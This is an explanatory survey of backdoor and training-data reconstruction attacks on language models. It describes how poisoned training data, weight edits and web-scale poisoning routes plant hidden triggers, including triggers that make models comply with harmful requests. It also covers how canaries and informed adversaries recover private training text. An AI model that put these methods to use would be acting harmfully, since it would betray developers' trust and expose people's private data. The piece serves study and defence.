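# Backdoor and training-data reconstruction attacks on large language models: threat models and main lines of research

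## What are a backdoor attack and a training-data reconstruction attack?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. Two families of attack exploit this way of learning. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data or the numbers so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word, pattern or circumstance appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. In a training-data reconstruction attack, someone uses a model to recover text from its training data.

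A backdoor damages the integrity of a model's behaviour, so the owner can no longer rely on it to act in use as it did in tests. Reconstruction damages the confidentiality of data and can expose a stranger's phone number even when the model works well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists backdoors among the poisoning attacks and data reconstruction among the attacks on privacy.

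### How a language model takes in text

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is probably "time". A separate sampling procedure then picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Most others involve chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

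The probability of a whole continuation follows by multiplication. If the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ follow a prompt *x*, then

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless it gives each token a probability close to 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage comes out word for word about once in 200 attempts, compared with about 60% of attempts at 0.99.

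During training, software measures the error between the model's probabilities and the token that came next. The gradient of that error gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The software makes a small change in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. The procedure does not distinguish useful patterns in English from details peculiar to one document, because learning either reduces the error.

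Developers train large language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large text collection produces a general model, which post-training turns into an assistant or agent. According to Xu and Parhi's *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the usual post-training methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide further training. Both are forms of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Because the stages use different data and often involve different organisations, they give attackers different openings.

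### Backdoors

The idea of a backdoor attack developed in image recognition research. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a neural network, or who downloads one that a stranger trained. The user tests the network on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A malicious trainer therefore wants the network to pass this test without seeing the images, and to give a different answer than an honestly trained network would on any input that contains the trigger.

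The user has fixed the architecture, so the trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the output, and can only choose the weights. Gu and colleagues tested whether the weights alone could make one network perform its original task and also respond to the trigger. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

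The attack worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, each turning one digit into another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. The researchers also tested it on American traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Inside the sign network, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, so training had produced a trigger detector that could not be added as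 a separate component.

They also took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might do. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived the retraining but was much weaker.

Backdoors in language models are constructed in much the same way, with text in place of images. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the construction formally. A clean dataset *D*-clean holds prompts *x* with the desired responses *y*. The attacker picks a trigger *t*, a function *g*(*x*, *t*) that inserts the trigger into a prompt, and a response *y*\*, called the payload. A second dataset, *D*-poison, pairs triggered prompts *g*(*x*, *t*) with *y*\*. The model then trains on the union of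 the two datasets. It can fit both only if its output depends on whether the trigger is present. The poison rate is *M*/*N*, where *M* of the *N* training examples come from the attacker.

Two measurements decide whether the attack worked:

- Attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the payload ÷ all triggered inputs
- Clean accuracy = correct answers on inputs without the trigger ÷ all inputs without the trigger

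*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A small open model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer in the question. The attacker puts a short phrase before the question in a fraction of the training examples and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. A working backdoor of this sort has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. If clean accuracy collapsed, the owner would notice and the attack would be useless. Success rates from different experiments are not always comparable, because the definition of success depends on the payload. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, for example, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success.

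Attacking a model is harder when it performs many tasks. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two conditions from image recognition and adds another: the model must do no worse than before on every task other than the target. The backdoor must also work however the user phrases the task. In experiments on models of 1.3 to 6 billion weights, small by present standards, some backdoors succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In the largest model, the success rate stayed above 90% for all twelve phrasings of a sentiment task that were not used in the poisoning. The added condition was met less well. Most models retained at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, and a careful owner might detect the loss.

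### What is not a backdoor

Data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, does not always involve a trigger. An attacker may want the model to perform badly overall, or to be wrong about one subject for every user. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the data made a classifier mislabel a chosen class 99% of the time. They expected the victim to detect this attack, because an ordinary test set would include that class. A backdoored model can pass such a test because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

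Attackers most often create backdoors by poisoning training data, and Xu and Parhi describe backdoors as a special type of data poisoning. That description is a little too narrow, because attackers can also write backdoors directly into a model's weights without poisoning any data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) covers both kinds.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a trained model reads during use, is distinct from a backdoor attack. Xu and Parhi report a borderline case called an "instruction backdoor", in which the maker of a customised assistant adds a secret rule to its system prompt so that any sentence with a certain feature receives a certain label. This looks just like a backdoor to the user, but the model's weights are unchanged and deleting the prompt removes the rule. A true backdoor is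 stored in the weights, so it remains wherever the model is deployed.

### Memorisation and the ways to recover it

The terms for reconstruction are less settled, and people often use "memorisation" to mean several things. Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, say a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They use different terms for how the copy is obtained. *Extraction* means that a user prompts the model intending to get the copy, and succeeds. *Regurgitation* means that the model outputs a copy, whatever the user intended. *Reconstruction* is the widest term and covers any way of recovering the text, including ones that bypass normal generation. Security researchers often use "extraction" a little differently, for attacks whose prompts the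 attacker builds without access to the training data.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish the back end from the front end. Memorisation happens at the back end, when training encodes text in the model's weights. Regurgitation and extraction happen at the front end, when someone runs the model. A filter on a chatbot's output can therefore stop regurgitation without removing the memorised text from the weights. A failed extraction is also weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised a text. Most researchers measure memorisation by attempting extraction, so the amount they recover is a lower bound on the amount memorised.

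The definition excludes outputs that merely resemble training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann show a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident. The character is easily recognisable, but no such picture existed beforehand, so the model generalised from other pictures rather than memorising this one.

*Membership inference* is a more limited attack, in which an attacker who already has a text determines only whether it was in the training data. The answer can still be sensitive, for example when the dataset consists of the records of patients with one disease.

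A model can output text from its training data without having memorised it, because a long enough prompt can supply the information it seems to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that one can find any newspaper article on a toothpick, given sufficiently exact instructions for measuring it. The text may also be predictable, since a good model of English will give a high probability to a well-known nursery rhyme whether or not the rhyme was in its training data. Showing memorisation therefore requires text that the model could neither have guessed nor received from the prompt.

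### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) used random numbers to meet this need. In a first trial, they added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network produced the remaining digits.

They turned the trial into a measuring method. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap at random, and inserts the result, which they called a canary, into the training data. With nine random digits there are a billion possible canaries, of which the model has seen one. After training, the tester uses the product given earlier to compute the probability of each candidate, then sorts the list. In their example the true canary came first, and the model rated it about 15 times as probable as the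 runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

The canary's place in the list is its rank, and exposure turns the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Without the model, finding the number among a billion candidates takes half a billion guesses on average. With the model, a guesser can work down the sorted list, so the number of guesses equals the canary's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio between these two counts, plus a constant. Since log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9 and log₂(1) is 0, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of about 30 bits, the maximum for a billion candidates. At rank 1,000 its exposure would be about 20 bits. In the middle of the list, it would be 1 bit, and this is where a canary the model had not memorised would fall on average. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so the exposure of a four-digit code can never be above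 13.3 bits.

At least for canaries, the 30 bits can only have come from the weights, because the digits were random and the prompt did not contain them.

Exposure also predicted whether a secret could be extracted. For nine-digit canaries, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the secret when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimate comes from a fitted curve and can exceed the true maximum.) Greedy decoding would have missed the canary in the example above, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so a casual user would not have found it by chance. Their search instead tried the most likely partial numbers first and needed about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for brute force.

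The effect also occurred with text that had not been planted. The researchers trained networks on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, which contained real credit card and social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten secrets they tested. Exposure rose while the network was still improving on unseen text and peaked when that improvement stopped, so the effect was not caused by training for too long. The effect was weaker at large scale. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which trained on billions of word sequences, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too little for extraction. Of the countermeasures the researchers tried in training, only differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the trained model, removed the effect.

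Those networks were tiny compared with current ones, and the figures are outdated, but the method is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to canaries in fine-tuned language models, partly because comparing likelihoods can detect slight memorisation even when the model never prints the code. Tests on real text, rather than planted canaries, need other kinds of calibration.

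Canaries and poisoned examples are similar kinds of training data. Both are inserted deliberately, have little to do with the rest of the data, and can later be brought back out by the right context. Poisoned examples made up a tenth of the training set in the digit experiment, while a single sentence was enough in the smallest canary experiments. Ordinary testing does not reveal the effects of either. The backdoored digit networks passed tests on clean images, and Carlini and colleagues found that two versions of one language model, trained to nearly the same accuracy, differed greatly in how strongly they had memorised the canary.

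## What must an attacker be able to see or change?

The experiments with digits and traffic signs assumed an attacker who trained the whole network. The canary tests assumed a tester who wrote the sentence containing the secret and could see the model's probability for every candidate secret. Few real attackers have this much control or access. How dangerous an attack is therefore depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can change.

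NIST's taxonomy separates what attackers can do from what they know. Someone attacking a generative model may control part of the training data, the model's weights, or documents the model reads in use, or may only be able to send queries. White-box attackers know everything about the system, grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers know almost nothing and use the system as any customer would.

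The following table lists nine attacker positions, the first five for backdoors and the last four for reconstruction. An adapter is a small file of extra weights added to an existing model to change its behaviour.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | Goal | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Public pages, published lists of data sources, open filtering tools | Text on pages that a crawler may collect | Plant a behaviour or bias in future models | Developers who pretrain on web text, and their users |
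| Annotator or data vendor | The prompts and instructions that come with the job | Example answers, or ratings of a model's answers | Plant a behaviour during post-training | The developer who buys the data, and its users |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Their own dataset and the tuned model's answers | The fine-tuning data, and through it one copy of the weights | Remove safety behaviour, or plant a backdoor in an application built on that copy | The service provider, or the application's users |
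| Publisher of weights or adapters | Everything about the model they publish | The weights themselves | Plant a behaviour that survives later fine-tuning | Anyone who downloads and builds on the model |
| Insider | Training data, code and weights | Any of these | Plant a behaviour that tests will miss | The employer and its users |
| User of a deployed model | Answers, sometimes with probabilities | Only their own prompts | Recover training text | The people or owners behind the text |
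| Holder of open weights | The weights, and so the probability of any text | Only their own copy | Recover training text without query limits or output filters | The same |
| Observer of gradients or successive versions | Updates from small batches of data, or the model before and after a change | Usually nothing | Recover the records behind an update or a deletion | Participants in joint training, or people who asked for deletion |
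| Informed adversary | All training records but one, the training algorithm and the weights | Nothing | Recover the last record | The person behind that record |

A backdoor attacker has to change something that goes into the model, while most reconstruction attackers only need to observe. Someone also has to supply the backdoor's trigger once the model is in use. In its chapter on predictive models, such as image classifiers, NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. An attacker who poisons the training data by publishing web pages can supply the trigger by using the finished model themselves, or can choose a trigger that ordinary users will type anyway.

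The positions can also combine. A publisher of weights may plant a privacy backdoor, which makes a model leak the data on which someone else later fine-tunes it. This may be why NIST's index of attacks on generative models lists backdoor poisoning under privacy compromises as well as integrity violations. The index puts model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the weights, under supply-chain attacks, and both data extraction and membership inference under privacy. NIST uses "reconstruction" as a heading only in its index for predictive models, so attacks that recover text from a language model appear under data extraction. The current edition dates from March 2025, and NIST has since announced an error on one page of the index, which it plans to correct in a future revision.

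### Privacy attacks as games

Cryptographers state an attacker's position exactly by describing a game. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), collected the games that researchers had written for machine learning and put them into one notation. In each game a challenger trains a model and keeps a secret. The adversary receives whatever the threat model allows and tries to guess the secret. For membership inference, the basic game has four steps:

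1. The challenger draws *n* records at random from some distribution. These form the training set *S*.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, it picks a record *z* from *S*. On tails, it draws *z* afresh from the distribution.
3. The challenger trains a model on *S*.
4. The adversary receives the model, the record *z*, the training algorithm, the distribution and *n*, and guesses how the coin fell.

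Blind guessing wins half the time, so the score should count only the gain over guessing. If *P* is the adversary's success rate and *G* is the best rate without the model, then

advantage = (*P* − *G*) / (1 − *G*)

Suppose that 90% of the people in a dataset share some attribute. An adversary who always guesses that attribute is right 90% of the time without using the model, and has an advantage of 0. An adversary who uses the model and is right 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, although their success rate is only 5 percentage points higher.

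Changing the threat model means changing a line of the game. In the black-box version, the challenger keeps the model and answers queries, perhaps only up to a fixed number and perhaps without giving probabilities. In the white-box version, the challenger gives the attacker the weights. NIST uses the term "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who also knows the training data. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model with secret training data is a white-box attacker by Salem and colleagues' definition and a grey-box attacker by NIST's.

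The choice of *z* matters just as much, because a random record measures the risk to an average person, while one the adversary picks measures the worst case. An attack that is right about 50% of the time across a population, no better than guessing, may still reliably identify a few unusual people.

Small details of a game can also give the adversary an advantage even when the model leaks nothing. Some researchers changed the second step so that, on tails, *z* could never be a member of *S*. Salem and colleagues consider a distribution in which one record turns up half the time. That record is almost certainly in any large training set, so under the new rule it almost never appears on tails. An adversary who ignores the model and says "member" whenever that record appears gets an advantage of nearly 0.5.

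In a reconstruction game, the adversary must recover a whole record rather than a single bit. The *targeted* version is the canary test from *The Secret Sharer* in different notation. The adversary knows the canary sentence except for the secret, knows the range of possible secrets, and must query the model to recover the one the challenger planted.

The *untargeted* version has no planted secret. The adversary queries the model and returns a set of texts, and the score is the fraction that were in the training set. Salem and colleagues call this fraction recall, though statisticians would usually call it precision. An adversary who returns only one text gets a perfect score if it is correct, so the score means little without the number of texts returned. Salem and colleagues recommend the untargeted game for measuring the realistic risk that someone will extract whatever training data they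 can, and the targeted game for auditing whether data of a known pattern can leak. A model can do well in one game and badly in the other, so someone worried about their own phone number needs the targeted result.

### The informed adversary

The last row of the table comes from *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022). Its adversary knows every training record except one and tries to recover the missing record from the finished weights. Similarly, if a company publishes the mean of ten salaries, anyone who knows nine of them can work out the tenth. Balle and colleagues proved that for a broad family of simple statistical models, including logistic regression, the adversary can recover the missing record exactly by solving a system of equations.

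This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, so the researchers trained a second network that took the attacked model's weights as input and returned a guess at the missing image. It produced close likenesses of training images from small image classifiers with up to 100,000 weights. Knowing the random weights from which training had started improved the results significantly, but the attacker didn't need to know the order in which training used the data. An outsider can know the starting weights when a company fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download that model.

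Balle and colleagues call this adversary unrealistic but give two reasons for studying it. A defence that works against someone who knows almost everything also works against someone who knows less, and differential privacy implicitly assumes the same adversary.

They turned the game into a standard called reconstruction robustness. Let π, the prior, describe what the adversary believes about the missing record *z* before seeing the model, and let ℓ(*z*, *ẑ*) be the error of the guess *ẑ*. A training procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust with respect to π and ℓ if, for every set of other records and every adversary,

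P[ℓ(*z*, *ẑ*) ≤ η] ≤ γ

This means that no adversary has more than a γ chance of coming within η of the true record. The right ℓ and η can't be determined mathematically, and Balle and colleagues regard the choice as a policy question for each application. For example, a reconstructed photograph of a car may violate the owner's privacy if the number plate is readable, even if the background is wrong.

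The value of γ also means little until one compares it with κ, the best chance of success for an adversary who never looks at the model. If the training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (a smaller ε is stricter), Balle and colleagues show that

γ = κ × e^ε

is a valid bound. At ε = 5, the multiplier is about 148. If the missing record is a random nine-digit number, κ is one in a billion and the adversary's chance stays below about one in 6.7 million. If the adversary has already narrowed the record down to two equally likely candidates, κ is 0.5, the bound comes to 74, and since no probability can exceed 1, it guarantees nothing. The same model can therefore keep a secret from strangers and offer no guarantee against someone who nearly knows it.

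### Can an outsider reach the pretraining data?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a large body of backdoor research generously assumes the attacker can already modify the training set. They asked whether an outsider could gain that ability, and found two ways to do it.

The first route uses datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. Website owners sometimes let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name can serve something different from what the dataset's compiler saw. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, they bought some lapsed names, returned an error to every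 visitor and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested on their own computers whether changing such a small share could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and left the captions unchanged. The resulting model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of trials.

The second route, frontrunning, targets datasets that copy a public source at known times. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the bad edit permanently. From the timing of past snapshots and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this estimate, and they say that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real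 attacker well below 6.5%.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the first route against two of the datasets and found none. The maintainers of six datasets responded to the researchers' warning by publishing cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader reject changed files. Rejecting those files also shrinks the dataset. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

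For language models, this evidence is suggestive at best. The purchased domains mostly concerned images, and Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text. That figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied the far larger remainder. Their attacker has no access to the developer's data, code or weights and can only post comments on other people's web pages. A comment reaches the training data if it passes three stages, so the probability is a product:

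P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through the software that produced Dolma 3. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. The researchers also ruled out advertisements as a route, because their text does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

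To poison 0.13% of documents, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues stress that this is about twice Wikipedia's share, but the comparison overstates what an attacker could realistically do. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place that many. On pages already known to have comments, each attempt would have about a 4% chance of success. These figures don't account for spam filters and moderators, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. They also tested only one filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

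An attacker who can poison the training data also needs the effect to survive later tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained small amounts of praise for one company over a rival, then tuned them on clean instructions. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7% of test pairs. After instruction tuning, the preference was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% in a clean model. Larger models kept less of the effect after tuning. The two largest kept under 15% of it, while the smallest kept about 40%.

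The two halves of the study do not match exactly. The poisoned comments averaged under 40 words, so 0.13% of documents would be a much smaller share of tokens. The poison also had no trigger, so the experiment tests data poisoning in general rather than a backdoor. An outsider can plausibly get text into a pretraining set, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that the text would still affect a finished assistant.

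### Strong assumptions and practical risk

Posting a web comment to poison pretraining data takes very little access. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on later stages of training assume access that ordinary web users lack. How strong an assumption is also depends on the target. White-box access is a strong assumption for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it.

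Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In an image classifier, an attacker who can relabel examples chooses which answer goes with the trigger. "Clean-label" attacks leave the labels alone. NIST considers them more realistic, but they typically need more poisoned examples. A web author has control over labels because the same person writes the question and the answer, while an annotator who only rates answers does not.

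Many experiments on language models also assume, less visibly, that the attacker knows the chat template, the layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Poison that looks like a conversation resembles what the finished assistant will see, but an outsider has to guess the layout, and such text is easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues compared a transcript of a user and an assistant, a plain question-and-answer format, and the same text without any labels. Before instruction tuning, the three formats worked equally well, moving the largest model's preference by 18 to 19 percentage points when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. After tuning, the effect was 2.6 points for the transcript, 2.2 for question-and-answer and −0.3 for the unlabelled text. Differences this small across three pairs of companies could be noise. If they are real, an attacker needs to imitate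 a conversation but doesn't need the exact template.

An attack that succeeds under strong assumptions shows that the weights can hold a hidden behaviour, or enough information to rebuild a record, but not how often someone in a weaker position would succeed. Balle and colleagues say that even if a version of their attack needed less computation and worked on larger models, it would not be practical for real-world adversaries, because nobody has all the records but one. If an informed adversary with the weights cannot recover a record, a customer with only a chat window can't either. But a customer's failure is little evidence of what someone with the weights could do.

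The real-world poisoning incidents that NIST lists required almost no privileged access. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers could influence the training data by using the product. NIST doesn't describe any of these incidents as a backdoor.

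## How has the research grown since 2020?

*Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers on backdoors, three on recovering training text, and sixteen on evasion attacks, in which a user rewords a sentence slightly so that a trained model misjudges it. By 2024, researchers were publishing at least thirty papers a year on poisoning and backdoors alone.

### Counting the papers

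That figure comes from the bibliographies of two later surveys. For *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) searched Semantic Scholar for papers released since 2018 whose title or abstract included terms for poisoning, language models and training. They screened the results by hand and kept 65. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) chose papers less formally for *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The table sorts the attack papers by the year given in each bibliography, and covers only the first 128 entries of the second.

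| Year | Fendley and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 1 |
| 2021 | 6 | 10 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 |
| 2023 | 16 | 17 |
| 2024 | 30 | 44 |
| No date | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 77 |

Deciding which entries were attack papers took some judgement. The columns can't be added together because many papers appear in both lists. The dates are also rough. Zhou and colleagues list at least six 2023 preprints under 2024, and one 2024 preprint under 2021. With those corrected, their count rises from 23 in 2023 to 39 in 2024, rather than from 17 to 44.

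Both lists are incomplete and stop at 2024. Survey writers probably find recent work more easily than old work, which would exaggerate the growth. Fendley and colleagues left out attacks that work only through the prompt and attacks on the software around a model. They included work on image generators and three projects that used poisoning for protective purposes, such as hiding personal names. There seems to be no comparable yearly count for reconstruction attacks.

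### Backdoors: from classifiers to agents

Early attacks mostly targeted text classifiers built from BERT, a Google model that developers fine-tuned for one task at a time, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Kurita, Michel and Neubig published an attack in 2020 that required some knowledge of the victim's intended task. According to Guo and colleagues, several groups removed this requirement in 2021 by tying the trigger to the model's internal representation of a sentence instead of to a label, so that the backdoor carried over into whatever classifier someone later built.

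Around 2023, researchers turned to instruction-tuned chat models. Because these models don't choose from a fixed set of labels, attackers could try to make them express a particular opinion, adopt a tone or refuse to answer. Fendley and colleagues describe experiments that tied a named person to positive sentiment, slanted a model's politics, or corrupted the human ratings used in post-training. The change was gradual. Researchers had already poisoned code-completion models in 2021, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were slanting machine-written summaries by 2022.

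Recent work has shifted toward poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), as Graf and colleagues did in 2026. Researchers have also turned to agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. This work had begun by 2024, since five of the papers from that year that Zhou and colleagues cite have agents in their titles. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) combines the two lines of research.

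### Reconstruction: from GPT-2 to task bots

Reconstruction research moved through a similar series of targets. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, and Nasr and colleagues later extracted training text from ChatGPT. *Memorization* (2025) attempted to reconstruct entire books, which the earlier studies had not.

In many of these attacks, the attacker has the model generate a large number of candidate texts, then uses membership inference to pick those most likely to come from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines how much membership inference contributes. The Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public competition, gave researchers a common test. All entrants received GPT-Neo, a small open model, along with 50-token openings of passages from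 its training data, and had to supply the next 50 tokens. The scoring counted how many passages they recovered before making a set number of wrong guesses, so entrants also had to judge which of their guesses were likely to be right.

This format suits a model that writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a text in which some or all tokens are blanked out and fills in the blanks over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one in the same way, each with 1.1 billion weights, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address and asked for the address. An address counted as extractable if 10,000 attempts would recover it with a probability of at least one half:

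1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000 ≥ 0.5

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, so the condition holds when *p* is at least about 1 in 14,400. Of 3,000 addresses, the ordinary model leaked 213 and the diffusion model leaked 16. The diffusion model leaked none when it filled in all the blanks in one step. Luo and colleagues prove that smaller steps raise the chance of an exact copy when the filling order is fixed, provided that seeing more of the correct text never makes the rest harder to guess.

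Diffusion models compared less favourably when attackers could use text on both sides of the gap. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models of 7 and 8 billion weights and revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. Revealing 25 tokens at each end recovered up to three times as many passages as revealing the first 50. They also considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court release, and tries to fill in the gaps. In this setting, one diffusion model reproduced 40.5% of the email addresses, compared with 35.9% for an ordinary model of similar size given only the preceding text. The ordinary model reproduced more than the diffusion model when its attacker also used the text after the gap to rank its guesses. The lower leakage that Luo and colleagues measured therefore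 depends partly on their use of a test designed for ordinary models. Both comparisons concern fine-tuning data, and Wang and Asokan trained on theirs for five passes to make sure there was something to extract.

Extracting training data from task bots, which book tables or hotels, required a different approach. These bots turn a conversation into a structured record, called a dialogue state, that might hold a restaurant, a time and a phone number. They are trained to produce the record but not to repeat the customer's words, so *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) targeted the records. Existing methods produced nonsense without the conversation as input, so the researchers restricted the output to the kinds of field the bot uses. They identified those fields by having ChatGPT play the customer. They also corrected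 the ranking of extracted records, which had favoured ones too generic to reveal much.

When the attacker had no other information, at best 67% of the individual values extracted, such as names, and 26% of the complete records came from the training data. When the attacker already had part of a record, precision rose to 100% for single values and over 70% for complete records in the best cases. These percentages describe the top 100 candidates after ranking, so they measure how reliable the attacker's best guesses were, not what share of customers was exposed. The attack needs the model's probabilities, which some services hide.

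### What BackdoorLLM measured

Researchers had long tested different backdoor attacks on different models and tasks. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) brought eight attacks into one benchmark, with more than 200 experiments on six model architectures. Five of the attacks poison fine-tuning data. One edits the model's weights, one manipulates its internal activity as it runs, and one plants a false reasoning step in the worked examples in a prompt. The payloads range from biased or toxic answers to jailbreaking, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.

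Data poisoning worked on every model. The five poisoned versions of Meta's open model Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with harmful requests about 10% of the time without the trigger and 90% with it. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied 89% of the time with the trigger, but this is much weaker evidence that the attacks worked, because the original model already complied 84% of the time. Success also depended on the behavior the attack was meant to produce. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same five attacks changed the sentiment of the model's answers on a topic in only 33% of triggered cases on average.

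The benchmark's results are mixed on whether larger models are easier to attack. Weight editing succeeded on nearly every triggered review with GPT-2. With Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on only 61%, compared with 48% without a trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant weights, which makes the ones to edit harder to find. The models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the cause.

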